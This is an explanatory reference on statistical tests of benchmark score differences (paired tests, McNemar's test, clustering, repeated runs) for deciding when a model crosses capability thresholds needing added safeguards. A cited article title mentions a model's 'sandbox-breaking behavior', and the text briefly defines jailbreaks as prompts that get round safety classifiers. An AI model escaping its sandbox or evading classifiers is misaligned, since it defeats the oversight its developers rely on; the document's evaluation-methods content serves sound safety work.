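# Using statistical tests of benchmark score differences to decide when an AI model needs added safeguards

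## Benchmark scores, capability thresholds and the decision between them

AI developers test a new model before they release it and use the results to decide whether it needs stronger safeguards than its predecessors had. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Each question or task is called an item. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), for example, consists of multiple-choice questions about virology, some with images, and a model's score on it lies between 0 and 1.

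A run is one complete pass of a model through a benchmark. Language models generate text partly at random, so a second run of the same model rarely gives exactly the same score. For this reason, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends several attempts at each item. Answers still vary somewhat when evaluators turn this randomness off, because the computers running the model process requests in changing batches.

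The decision often involves comparing a new model, called the candidate model, with a reference model, an earlier one that the developer has already judged acceptable. All differences below are candidate minus reference, so a positive number means that the candidate scored higher. A release criterion is a rule that the developer sets in advance for using test results to decide on release and safeguards.

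### Capability thresholds and what they trigger

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a policy requires added safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that nine of the twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025 set such thresholds. The AI company Anthropic describes the principle behind its policy as "if-then", meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards.

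Biology is the standard example. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body, found that the body's members all used slight variations on one threshold: whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other resources available to them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls its version CB-1 and applies it to systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A higher level, CB-2, covers models that can replace the scarce specialists otherwise needed to develop novel weapons.

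Neither definition contains a number, so whether a model meets it depends on the meaning of "significantly", which the Frontier Model Forum admits is ambiguous and leaves to each developer's judgement. A benchmark score can therefore be evidence that a model has crossed the threshold, but the threshold is not defined as a score.

Safeguards are the measures a policy attaches to a threshold. For CB-1, Anthropic's policy lists classifiers (separate AI models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), exemptions for vetted users, continual attempts to find jailbreaks (prompts that get round the classifiers), and security against theft of the model. Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) also includes a 2024 plan to layer the classifiers, with a fast check while the model is answering and a slower, more thorough one afterwards.

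Ordinary users notice these measures. In Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, the classifiers block most biology research tasks and an older model, Opus 5, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Such filters also block some harmless requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company had cut the biology blocks on an earlier version by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms.

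### Two questions about one score

A developer may want to use a candidate model's score to judge whether it is more capable than a reference model that has already passed. If it is not, the developer can argue that the safeguards that were enough for the reference model are also enough for the candidate. Or the developer may want to know whether the candidate is above a fixed threshold, regardless of how earlier models did.

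Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, its published account of how it tested them, compares VCT scores with both a fixed cutoff and the scores of earlier models. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has tighter safeguards. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the VCT, above the cutoff of 0.221, which is the average score of human experts. Two earlier models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5, scored 0.55 and 0.59. On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, the cutoff was 0.80 and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic calls a score above one of these cutoffs "notable" and treats it as one piece of evidence about CB-1.

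The difference between 0.221 and 0.58 is too large to be luck on a test of any reasonable length, so that comparison needs no statistics. Comparing 0.81 with a line of 0.80, or 0.58 with 0.55 or 0.59, does. The VCT line no longer helps to sort recent models because all three are far above it, which leaves only the comparison with a reference.

Anthropic has relied on that comparison. In July 2026 it judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5, and so gave it the same protections as the older Opus 4.8. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 on virology, and asked why Fable 5 needed its stricter biology filters if Opus 5 could do without them. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as differing "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 on the chemical and biological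 tests, and this time Anthropic applied the stricter filters.

Phrases like "does not exceed" and "only modestly" are claims about the size of a difference. Checking them requires choosing a margin, which is the largest increase in score that would still be immaterial, and estimating how much of the observed difference could be due to chance.

### Chance error, explained with a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 58 times in 100 tosses. It may be biased, or it may be fair and just happened to land heads a little more often than usual.

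The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a proportion, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed share and n is the number of tosses. With an observed share of 0.58 from 100 tosses, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42/100), or about 0.049, so the estimate is typically off by about five percentage points.

A 95 percent confidence interval is the range from 1.96 standard errors below the observed rate to 1.96 above it, here about 48 to 68 percent heads. The 95 percent describes the method. If many people each tossed the coin 100 times and computed a range this way, about 95 in 100 of their ranges would contain the coin's true rate. This range includes both 50 and 65 percent, so the tosses are compatible with a fair coin and also with one that lands heads 65 percent of the time.

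A significance test of the same data starts from a null hypothesis, which the tester assumes is true unless the data contradict it strongly enough. Here the null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. A fair coin gives a split of 58 to 42 or a more lopsided one, in either direction, about 13 percent of the time, so the p-value is 0.13. The tester rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below the significance level, which by convention is often 0.05. At that level, 58 heads is not enough to call the coin biased, because the tester would need at least 61 heads or at most 39.

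Now suppose the coin is biased and lands heads 58 percent of the time in the long run. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. With 100 tosses, this coin reaches 61 heads only about 31 percent of the time, so the tester misses the bias in more than two attempts out of three. With 1,000 tosses of the same coin, the power is above 99 percent.

Benchmark items behave roughly like coin tosses, although some items are much harder than others. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends that evaluators treat a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. A model can then outscore another because it is better or because the sampled questions happened to suit it.

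Take the scores 0.58 and 0.55 and place them on an invented benchmark of 100 items. The candidate answers 58 correctly and the reference 55, a difference of +3 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.58 × 0.42/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100), or about 7 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from −11 to +17. The candidate could be a good deal weaker than the reference or a great deal stronger. The p-value, on the null hypothesis that the models are equally capable, is 0.67. If the benchmark had 10,000 items and the scores were the same, the interval would run from +1.6 to +4.4 and the p-value would be below 0.0001. Someone who knew only that the gap was three points could not tell these two situations apart. (Evaluators can do better than this calculation by working with the paired difference, the candidate's score minus the reference's on the same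 item, since both models tend to find the same items hard.)

The VCT is a real example. Between the two system cards, Anthropic updated its version of the test to support the reasoning settings of newer models. Under the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, a difference of +0.03 with Opus 5 as the candidate. Under the new version, they scored 0.55 and 0.59, a difference of −0.04. The same two models had switched order. The cause may be chance, the new settings or some of each, and the four scores alone aren't enough to tell which. Anthropic does not regard these deviations as meaningful differences in CB-1 capability. That is sensible, but if gaps of three or four points mean nothing, then a gap of that size in the reassuring direction is no reason to clear a model either.

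### Two ways to be wrong

A developer who uses a statistical test to decide whether a model needs added safeguards can make two kinds of error. If the null hypothesis is that the candidate is no more capable than the reference, wrongly rejecting it leads the developer to add unnecessary safeguards, and biologists lose access to a useful tool. If the developer fails to reject the hypothesis when it is false, they leave out safeguards that the model should have had.

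The usual procedure limits the rate of needless safeguards to the significance level, commonly 5 percent, but sets no limit on the rate of missed ones. That rate is one minus the power, and it depends on the number of items and the size of the true difference. In the coin example with 100 tosses, it was 69 percent. A developer who adds no safeguards because a small benchmark showed no significant difference has accepted a risk of this kind, probably without calculating it. One remedy is the non-inferiority test, which comes from medicine and reverses the burden of proof. The developer has to show that the candidate is not worse than the reference by more than the margin, where "worse" means more capable of harm.

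### From a score to a safeguard

Even a perfect test of a score difference would not settle whether a model needs safeguards, because that decision requires three inferences: from measured scores to true performance on similar items, from true performance to dangerous ability, and from dangerous ability to the need for safeguards.

Statistics helps mainly with inferring true performance from measured scores, and "true performance" can mean two things. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on the particular items in a benchmark from its accuracy across the wider population of similar items. Estimates of the second are more uncertain because the benchmark items are themselves a sample. According to *New Report*, a summary by NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, two models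 can differ significantly on the particular items but not across the wider population. For a decision about biological weapons, accuracy across the wider population is what matters, because attackers won't limit themselves to the questions in the benchmark.

Some errors at this stage are not due to chance, so adding more items will not remove them. Contamination, a model's exposure to a benchmark's items or answers before or during the test, raises the model's score without raising its ability. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability, and if they do it badly, the score is too low.

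Biologists are better placed than statisticians to judge whether good performance on the items amounts to dangerous ability. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and external validity if its results carry over to real conditions. Anthropic intends to drop one of its biology tests, on designing DNA fragments that evade the screening done by gene synthesis companies, because it doubts that a high score means the designs would probably work in a living cell. Saturated benchmarks are also a problem, because the best models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes them, and a dangerous gain in ability may not raise the scores.

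The last inference, from dangerous ability to the need for safeguards, depends on facts about the world outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that information alone may not be enough for an attacker who still lacks a laboratory and materials. It advises developers to base decisions on several kinds of evidence, and lists how test performance translates into risk as an open question. Developers often act before they are sure. In 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out that a model had reached its highest threshold for cyberattack capability. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1's help with dual-use biology research, although it had determined that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

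## What a benchmark score estimates and what repeated runs add

In NIST AI 800-3 (February 2026), Keller and colleagues call the two kinds of true performance benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Suppose a model could answer every item in a benchmark thousands of times. Each item would have a success rate, such as 1 if the model always got it right, 0 if it never did, or 0.6 if it got it right 60% of the time. Benchmark accuracy is the average of these rates over the items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is the average over the wider population of similar items.

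Evaluators usually estimate both with the share of correct answers, although the confidence interval for generalized accuracy has to be wider. According to NIST, they often don't say clearly which of the two they are estimating.

A decision about a capability threshold needs generalized accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives two cases where only the fixed set of questions matters: a driving test whose questions are public, and a famous open problem worth solving for its own sake. A virology benchmark fits neither case. Benchmark accuracy is enough for narrower jobs, such as checking whether a software update changed the score on the same test. Developers set cutoffs such as 0.80 on a named test to learn about ability beyond the test, even though the cutoff literally refers to benchmark accuracy.

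### The objection that benchmark items are not a random sample

The usual formulas for generalized accuracy assume that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from a larger population, which Miller (2024) describes as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the paper behind Anthropic's advice on this subject. This assumption is rarely true, because benchmark developers write questions, commission them from experts or take them from existing exams. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 27.0 percent relied on convenience sampling (using whatever items were at hand), while 17.1 percent used random or stratified sampling for at least some of their items. It gives the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a score on it may be a poor guide to performance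 on problems with awkward numbers.

Collecting more data does not correct for a biased sample. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) showed this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, using chatbot conversations in which users had rated every response. They sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then estimated average satisfaction as if the samples were random. The error persisted as the samples grew, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true average far less than 95 percent of the time.

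One recommendation is to define a finite set of tasks and draw from it with known probabilities, because the confidence interval then doesn't depend on an imaginary population of tasks. A developer could commission a large bank of virology questions and test each model on a random selection. The result would apply only to that bank, so biologists would still have to judge whether its questions represent the work of making a weapon.

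The objection is correct, but it does not justify using the narrower interval for benchmark accuracy. That interval avoids the doubtful assumption only because it measures uncertainty about a different quantity. The wider interval can be read more modestly, as describing how much the score might have changed if the same authors had written another set of items in the same way. Read this way, it is a minimum for the uncertainty about ability beyond the test.

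### The variance of a mean score

Variance is the square of the standard error, and it is easier to work with because the variances of independent errors add. Let xᵢ be the model's long-run success rate on item i. If each answer is scored as either right or wrong, the score for a single answer to that item has variance xᵢ(1 − xᵢ). This is zero for an item the model always or never solves, and highest, at 0.25, for an item it solves half the time.

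Now let the model answer each of n items K times, and take the average score on each item. That average varies for two reasons:

- A different item would have had a different success rate. The variance of xᵢ across the population is the item variance.
- On a given item, the K answers scatter around xᵢ. The average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) over items is the within-item variance, and averaging K independent answers divides it by K.

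The two parts add, by a rule that statisticians call the law of total variance. Averaging over n independent items then divides the sum by n:

variance of the mean score = (item variance + within-item variance / K) / n

For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, so the item variance drops out and only (within-item variance / K) / n remains.

A benchmark of 400 items might have an item variance of 0.15 and a within-item variance of 0.08. These values would fit a model that answers about 64 percent of items correctly. With one run, the standard error for the wider population is √((0.15 + 0.08)/400), or 2.4 percentage points.

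| Runs per item (K) | Standard error for the wider population, in points | Standard error for these 400 items only, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1.99 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | 1.94 | 0 |

Ten runs cut the standard error for the fixed set of items by more than two thirds, but they cut it by only about a sixth for the wider population of items, and no number of runs brings that below 1.9 points. The 95 percent interval for the wider population narrows from about ±4.7 points to ±3.9. If the developer had instead collected the same 4,000 answers from 4,000 different items, the standard error would have been 0.76 points. For estimating the population score, ten runs of this benchmark are as precise as one run of a benchmark with 582 items, and unlimited runs would be as precise as one run with 613.

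Treating the 4,000 answers from ten runs as independent observations also gives 0.76 points, which is 2.6 times too small for the wider population and 1.7 times too large for the fixed set. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect of the same mistake on real data from five runs of a programming benchmark. The pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

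The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Miller shows that this assumption fails on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, because a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions at once. Allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. The usual way of turning a standard error into an interval also relies on a large-sample approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that it understates the uncertainty when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items.

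### How much repeated runs help on real tests

How much repeated runs help depends on how the total variance splits between item variance and within-item variance. Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs of each. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 percent of the problems, which left little variation between runs to average out. Unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 14 percent for the median model and by 23 percent for the most variable model. In the worked example, they would narrow it by 19 percent.

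These results come from one benchmark at a low temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents in simulated conversations, found nearly the opposite pattern. On the measures graded by another model, differences between repeated trials of the same scenario made up 40 to 80 percent of the variance. On a test like that, a score based on one run per scenario is much less precise than a score based on several.

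Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove within-item variance. He gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the item variance is 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every success rate becomes 0 or 1. The within-item variance disappears, and the item variance rises to 1/4. The total for a single run is unchanged, but repeated runs can no longer reduce it. Wang saw a similar shift on a real coding benchmark, where run-to-run noise was larger than item noise at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, with about the same total.

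An evaluator who has run a test only once cannot tell how the total variance splits into within-item variance and item variance. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs to estimate this split, which they consider a better reason for repeating a test than the gain in precision. If a model solves an item in a share p of K runs, the item's estimated within-item variance is p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1), and the evaluator averages this over all items. The estimate of the item variance is the variance of the items' average scores minus the averaged within-item variance divided by K. Evaluators sometimes compare only the total scores of a few runs, which is much less reliable. In a simulation by Wang with 100 items and five runs, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the item-by-item estimate.

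So repeated runs give a precise score on the items in the benchmark and an estimate of how consistent the model is. They cannot make up for having too few items, or the wrong ones. (They are worth more in a comparison of two models on the same items, because much of the item variance cancels out.)

### Where run-to-run variation comes from

The most familiar source of variation between runs is the random choice of words. Another is that the hardware processes requests in changing batches. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes these changes to the load on the servers, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

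Agents act over many steps, and the environment they work in can also change their scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by agents at SWE-Bench-Verified, a software benchmark. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Computing resources also affect scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the gap between the best- and worst-resourced setups reached 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

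When another model marks the answers, the grader is a further source of error. It may mark the same answer differently on two occasions, and it may favour the style of a particular model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) separates these effects and concludes that only adding graders, not adding items, reduces the error from a grader's bias towards a particular system.

Repetition does not average out all of this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes random components, such as the item, the prompt wording and the repeat, from fixed choices, such as the temperature and the scoring method. Averaging shrinks the random components, but a fixed choice shifts every run in the same direction. Ten runs on an under-resourced server, for example, give a precise estimate of what the model can do there, but they don't remove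 the server's effect on the score. Measuring the effect of a fixed choice requires varying it.

### ReasonBENCH

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025), one of the larger studies of repeated runs, ran each configuration 30 times on six tasks, including arithmetic puzzles, coding, science problems and writing sonnets. One part compared 12 models, and the other compared 10 reasoning strategies on a single small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. A strategy is a procedure for using the model, such as asking for an answer directly or searching through a tree of partial solutions.

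On HotpotQA, a question-answering task, the leading strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77 percent of head-to-head runs, and the leading model beat its nearest competitor in 88 percent. Someone who ran each strategy once would have ranked the two strategies wrongly almost a quarter of the time. If the run scores follow a bell curve, averaging five runs of each strategy would raise the 77 percent to about 95. Repeated runs therefore make the ranking more reliable, but only for the 100 questions tested.

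Potatmitis and colleagues also divided up the variance in item scores. About three quarters of it came from the task, the system, the item, their combinations and, to a small extent, the length of the answers. Differences between whole runs accounted for only 1.2 percent in the comparison of strategies and 0.6 percent in the comparison of models. The remaining quarter or so would include differences in a system's answers to the same item across runs. The small share for whole runs gives some support to the assumption, in the formula above, that errors on different items within a run are independent.

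They then tried to make the scores more stable. At temperature zero, the scores were about as spread out as at 0.7. Clearer prompts and better software for reading the answers raised the average for direct questioning from 0.11 to 0.31, but the intervals stayed about as wide. Asking models to reason for longer made no reliable difference. The scores became more stable when they gave search strategies an exact checker for intermediate steps, which they tested on the arithmetic puzzles, and when they used the larger model within a family.

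The typical 95 percent interval for a model's score was about 5 points wide with 3 runs, 3.2 with 10, and 1.9 with 30. These intervals come from resampling the runs while keeping the items fixed, so they are intervals for benchmark accuracy. Each task had 50 to 109 items. For a 100-item task with the worked example's item variance of 0.15, the interval for generalized accuracy would be at least 15 points wide, no matter how many runs were done.

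### Mixed models

Developers who cannot get more items can try to get more information from the ones they have. Keller and colleagues propose doing this with generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each item has a difficulty, and the difference between them determines the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. The statistician treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution and estimates abilities and difficulties together from the answers of many AI models.

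They applied this to 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model and simple averaging gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed model's intervals were narrower. Averaging several runs per item gave intervals of intermediate width. For benchmark accuracy, the standard textbook calculation gave intervals that were much too wide because it treats differences between items as chance error.

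Chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond had particularly high estimated difficulty for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates, so a developer who picks "expert-level" questions by their labels may not be picking questions that are hard for a model.

Mixed-effects models can also separate variance between items from variance within items. A group of AI models averaged roughly 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about spotting invalid arguments. Their results varied less within items and more between items on the table task than on the argument task. Repeated runs would therefore improve precision more on the argument task, while extra items would help more on the table task, a difference the average scores alone don't show.

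The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, only some of which an evaluator can check against the data. The simple version above assumes that an item that is hard for one model is also relatively hard for the others. Potatmitis and colleagues found that particular combinations of system and item were among the larger sources of variance, so this may be a poor approximation. It would be especially poor for a candidate model that had improved sharply on only a few dangerous kinds of item. Before relying on a mixed model for a safeguards decision, a developer would be wise to check that the simpler, wider interval leads to the same conclusion.

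## Paired tests of two models on the same items

Wang uses an example about exams to explain why evaluators should compare two models item by item. Suppose one student scores 50 percent on this year's exam and another scored 60 percent on last year's. The second student may be better, or last year's exam may have been easier. If both had taken the same exam, a difference in difficulty could not explain the ten-point gap, so the gap would be stronger evidence that the second student is better.

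An unusually hard set of items lowers both models' scores, so most of its effect cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. The calculation near the start of this reference, for two scores on 100 items, did not account for this cancellation, so its standard error was too large.

### The variance of a difference

Let C be the candidate's score on an item and R the reference's score on the same item. With n independent items,

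variance of the difference in mean scores = (Var(C) + Var(R) − 2 Cov(C, R)) / n

The covariance, Cov(C, R), measures how much the two scores vary together from item to item. It is positive if the models tend to succeed on the same items. It would be zero if the models had answered separate random samples of items, and the formula would then reduce to the unpaired one.

An evaluator doesn't have to estimate the three terms separately. Let dᵢ be the paired difference on item i, and let d̄ be the average of these differences. The paired standard error is

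√( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

The formula is standard in statistics. Miller introduced it to language-model evaluation in 2024 and recommended that developers publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation r between the two models' item scores. Readers can use r to calculate the paired standard error from the models' separate standard errors, as √(SE_C² + SE_R² − 2r × SE_C × SE_R).

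Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular benchmarks. If the two models have similar standard errors, a correlation of 0.3 makes the paired standard error 16 percent smaller than the unpaired one, and 0.7 makes it 45 percent smaller. The only extra work is record-keeping, because the developer needs item-level results for both models, on the same items with the same scoring. A developer who kept only the reference model's total score, or changed the benchmark after testing it, has to run the reference model again or use the unpaired standard error.

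### An example with 400 items

Suppose a candidate and a reference each answer the same 400 items once, with these results:

| | Reference right | Reference wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate right | 230 | 36 | 266 |
| Candidate wrong | 24 | 110 | 134 |
| Total | 254 | 146 | 400 |

The candidate scores 66.5 percent and the reference 63.5 percent, a difference of +3.0 points.

The unpaired standard error is √(0.665 × 0.335/400 + 0.635 × 0.365/400), or 3.4 points. The difference is 0.89 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.37.

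For the paired calculation, the difference is +1 on 36 items, −1 on 24 and 0 on the other 340. The mean squared difference is 60/400, or 0.15. Subtracting the square of the mean difference, 0.03², gives a variance of 0.149. The paired standard error is √(0.149/400), or 1.9 points, so the mean difference of 3 points is about 1.55 standard errors from zero and the p-value is about 0.12. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.8 to +6.8 points, compared with −3.6 to +9.6 for the unpaired test.

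The two models' scores have a correlation of 0.67, near the top of Anthropic's range, and pairing cuts the variance of the score difference to a third. With separate samples, the developer would need about 1,220 items per model to get the same precision. Still, the paired interval includes zero and a rise of more than six points, so these data don't establish a rise or rule out a large one.

Readers often have only the two total scores. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's score, where p is its accuracy. This rule gives a standard error of 2.4 points in the example, which is somewhat above the true 1.9 but much closer to it than the unpaired 3.4.

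### McNemar's test

The 340 items on which the models agree contribute nothing to the three-point difference. In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar proposed a test that uses only the disagreements. If the models are equally capable, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The candidate won 36 of the 60 tosses here, and the test statistic is

(36 − 24)² / (36 + 24) = 2.4

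Under the null hypothesis, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.12. This agrees with the result from the paired standard error because the two calculations differ only in the variance. McNemar's test uses 0.15 instead of 0.149 because it assumes that the true difference is zero.

A split of 36 to 24 would give the same p-value on a benchmark of 4,000 items, but the difference in scores would be only 0.3 points. A developer who has set a margin therefore needs the interval as well as the p-value.

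The chi-squared approximation is poor when the models disagree on only a few items, so evaluators often use an exact version of the test, also called the exact sign test, which adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly. The probability of 36 or more heads in 60 fair tosses is 0.078, and doubling this to allow for a split in either direction gives a two-sided p-value of 0.155. With five or fewer disagreements, the exact two-sided p-value is always above 0.05, even if all of them favour the candidate.

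The exact test rejects a true null hypothesis less often than its nominal level allows. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of McNemar's test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5 percent level, the exact test's false-alarm rate averaged 2.0 percent and never passed 3.7 percent. The chi-squared version's rate exceeded 5 percent in 29 percent of scenarios, with a maximum of 5.4 percent. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts the probability of the observed split at half weight. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5 percent, and it had almost as much power as the chi-squared version. For the 400-item example, it gives a p-value of 0.124.

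A cautious test will miss more real rises in capability, because it less often rejects the hypothesis that one model is no more capable than the other. That is a reason to prefer the mid-p test for safeguard decisions, at least on small benchmarks. Caution can be attractive in medicine, where a false alarm might mean approving a useless treatment.

The chi-squared and exact versions of the test rarely disagree on larger benchmarks, but they can. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found a gap of 0.46 points between two open models on 10,042 common-sense questions. The p-value was 0.049 with the chi-squared version and 0.054 with the exact version. A developer who chose the version after seeing the results could have reported the gap as either significant or not significant at the 0.05 level, so the release criterion should specify which version to use.

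### Scores that are not just right or wrong

Many benchmarks give partial credit, for example by counting how many steps of a laboratory protocol a model gets right. McNemar's test doesn't apply directly to such scores, but two resampling methods do.

A paired bootstrap draws n items at random from the n items in the benchmark, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps the two models' scores on each item together and records the average difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of these average differences forms the confidence interval. Kotawala recommends this method for graded scores. Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated, because the paired standard error gives much the same answer.

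A permutation test checks whether the two models are interchangeable, in which case swapping their scores on any item would make no systematic difference. The evaluator swaps the two scores on each item with probability 1/2, recomputes the average difference, and repeats this m times. If b of the shuffled differences are at least as large as the real one, the p-value for a rise is (b + 1)/(m + 1). The test's false alarm rate stays at or below the significance level for any number of items, so it is useful on the small benchmarks that concern Bowyer and colleagues.

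Converting graded scores to right-or-wrong scores before testing discards information. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared a language model with a compressed version of it on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers that they scored from 0 to 1. The permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0014 on the original scores, but 0.047 when they counted every score above 0.5 as right and the rest as wrong.

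### Several runs of each model

If each model answers each item several times, the evaluator should average the answers to each item, then compute the paired differences from the averages. A paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error and compares the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of items. A permutation test on the averages also works. For more than two models, the usual extension is repeated-measures analysis of variance. With only two models, it reduces to the paired t-test, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out.

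Treating repeated answers to the same item as separate items in McNemar's test repeats the pooling mistake that Zhou and colleagues measured for single scores. Kübler and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model's repeated runs are all identical. In the 400-item example, ten identical runs would raise the disagreement counts from 36 and 24 to 360 and 240. The p-value would fall from 0.12 to about one in a million, even though the extra runs add no information.

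Some evaluators take a majority vote over the runs instead. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark of research questions that require looking up facts and calculating with them, does this with three runs on 268 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1 percent and Gemini Flash 18.4 percent, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.243. Voting gives each item the single pass-or-fail result that the test needs, but it changes what the score measures. A model that solves an item one time in five passes a three-run vote only about 10 percent of the time. The vote therefore hides occasional successes, which matter for dangerous tasks because an attacker can try again.

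The variance of the difference between two averages shows why repeated runs help more in a paired comparison than they do for a single score. It is

(variance of the true difference across items + within-item variance of C / K + within-item variance of R / K) / n

where K is the number of runs of each model. Pairing shrinks only the first term, so the within-item terms become a larger share of the total. Suppose that each model's within-item variance in the 400-item example is 0.05. Five runs of each model would then cut the paired standard error from 1.9 to 1.3 points, but the unpaired one only from 3.4 to 3.1.

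Wang found that run-to-run noise was usually the larger part of the noise in a paired comparison. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired test with one run per model typically needed a difference of 11 points for significance. Either pairing or averaging over runs reduced this to 8 points, and both together to between 2 and 4.

### Items that come in groups

All of these tests assume independent items, but that assumption can fail in comparisons, as it did for single scores on DROP. If a biology benchmark has a group of ten questions, called a cluster, about each of forty laboratory protocols, a candidate that has learned one protocol better than the reference has will probably do better on several questions in that cluster.

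The clustered standard error allows for this. For each cluster c, the evaluator adds up dᵢ − d̄ over its items to get a total T_c. The standard error is then

√( Σ T_c² ) / n

If the deviations within a cluster tend to have the same sign, they add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. Miller reports that the standard error of a single score rose from 0.46 to 0.51 points on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, and from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

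With clusters of equal size m, clustering multiplies the variance by roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. For a comparison of two models, ρ is the correlation of the paired differences, not of the scores. If ρ is 0.1 in the 400-item example, 80 clusters of five items raise the paired standard error from 1.9 to 2.3 points and the p-value from 0.12 to 0.19. With the same ρ, ten clusters of 40 items raise the standard error to 4.3 points, which is larger than the unpaired standard error that ignores clusters.

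The usual corrections for clustering also become unreliable when there are few clusters. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school math problem from a template. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

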